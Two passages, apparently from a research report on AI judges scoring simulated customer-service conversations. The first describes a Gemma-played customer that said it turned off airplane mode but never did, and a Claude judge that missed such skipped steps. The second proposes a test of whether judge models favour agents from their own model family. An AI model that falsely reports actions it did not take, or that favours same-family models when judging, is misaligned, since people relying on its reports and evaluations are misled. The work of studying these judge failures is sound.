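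An unrelated judge can miss plain facts too. In Jain and Sandhu's telecom tasks, the customer sometimes has to change a setting on its own phone, and a log records whether it did. According to the log, the customer skipped such a step in 54 conversations. In 23 of these, the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found nothing wrong with the customer's conduct. One customer, played by a Gemma model, said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

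A direct comparison would score the same conversations using both the database and a model judge. In Singh and colleagues' benchmark, GLM and Qwen agents already face the same two customers. A GLM judge and a Qwen judge could read those conversations, without seeing the database, and decide whether each agent had done what the customer wanted. Checking their verdicts against the database would show whether each judge wrongly passed more failed attempts by agents from its own model family than the other judge did. This would measure the judge's favouritism separately from any advantage the agent gained during the conversation.
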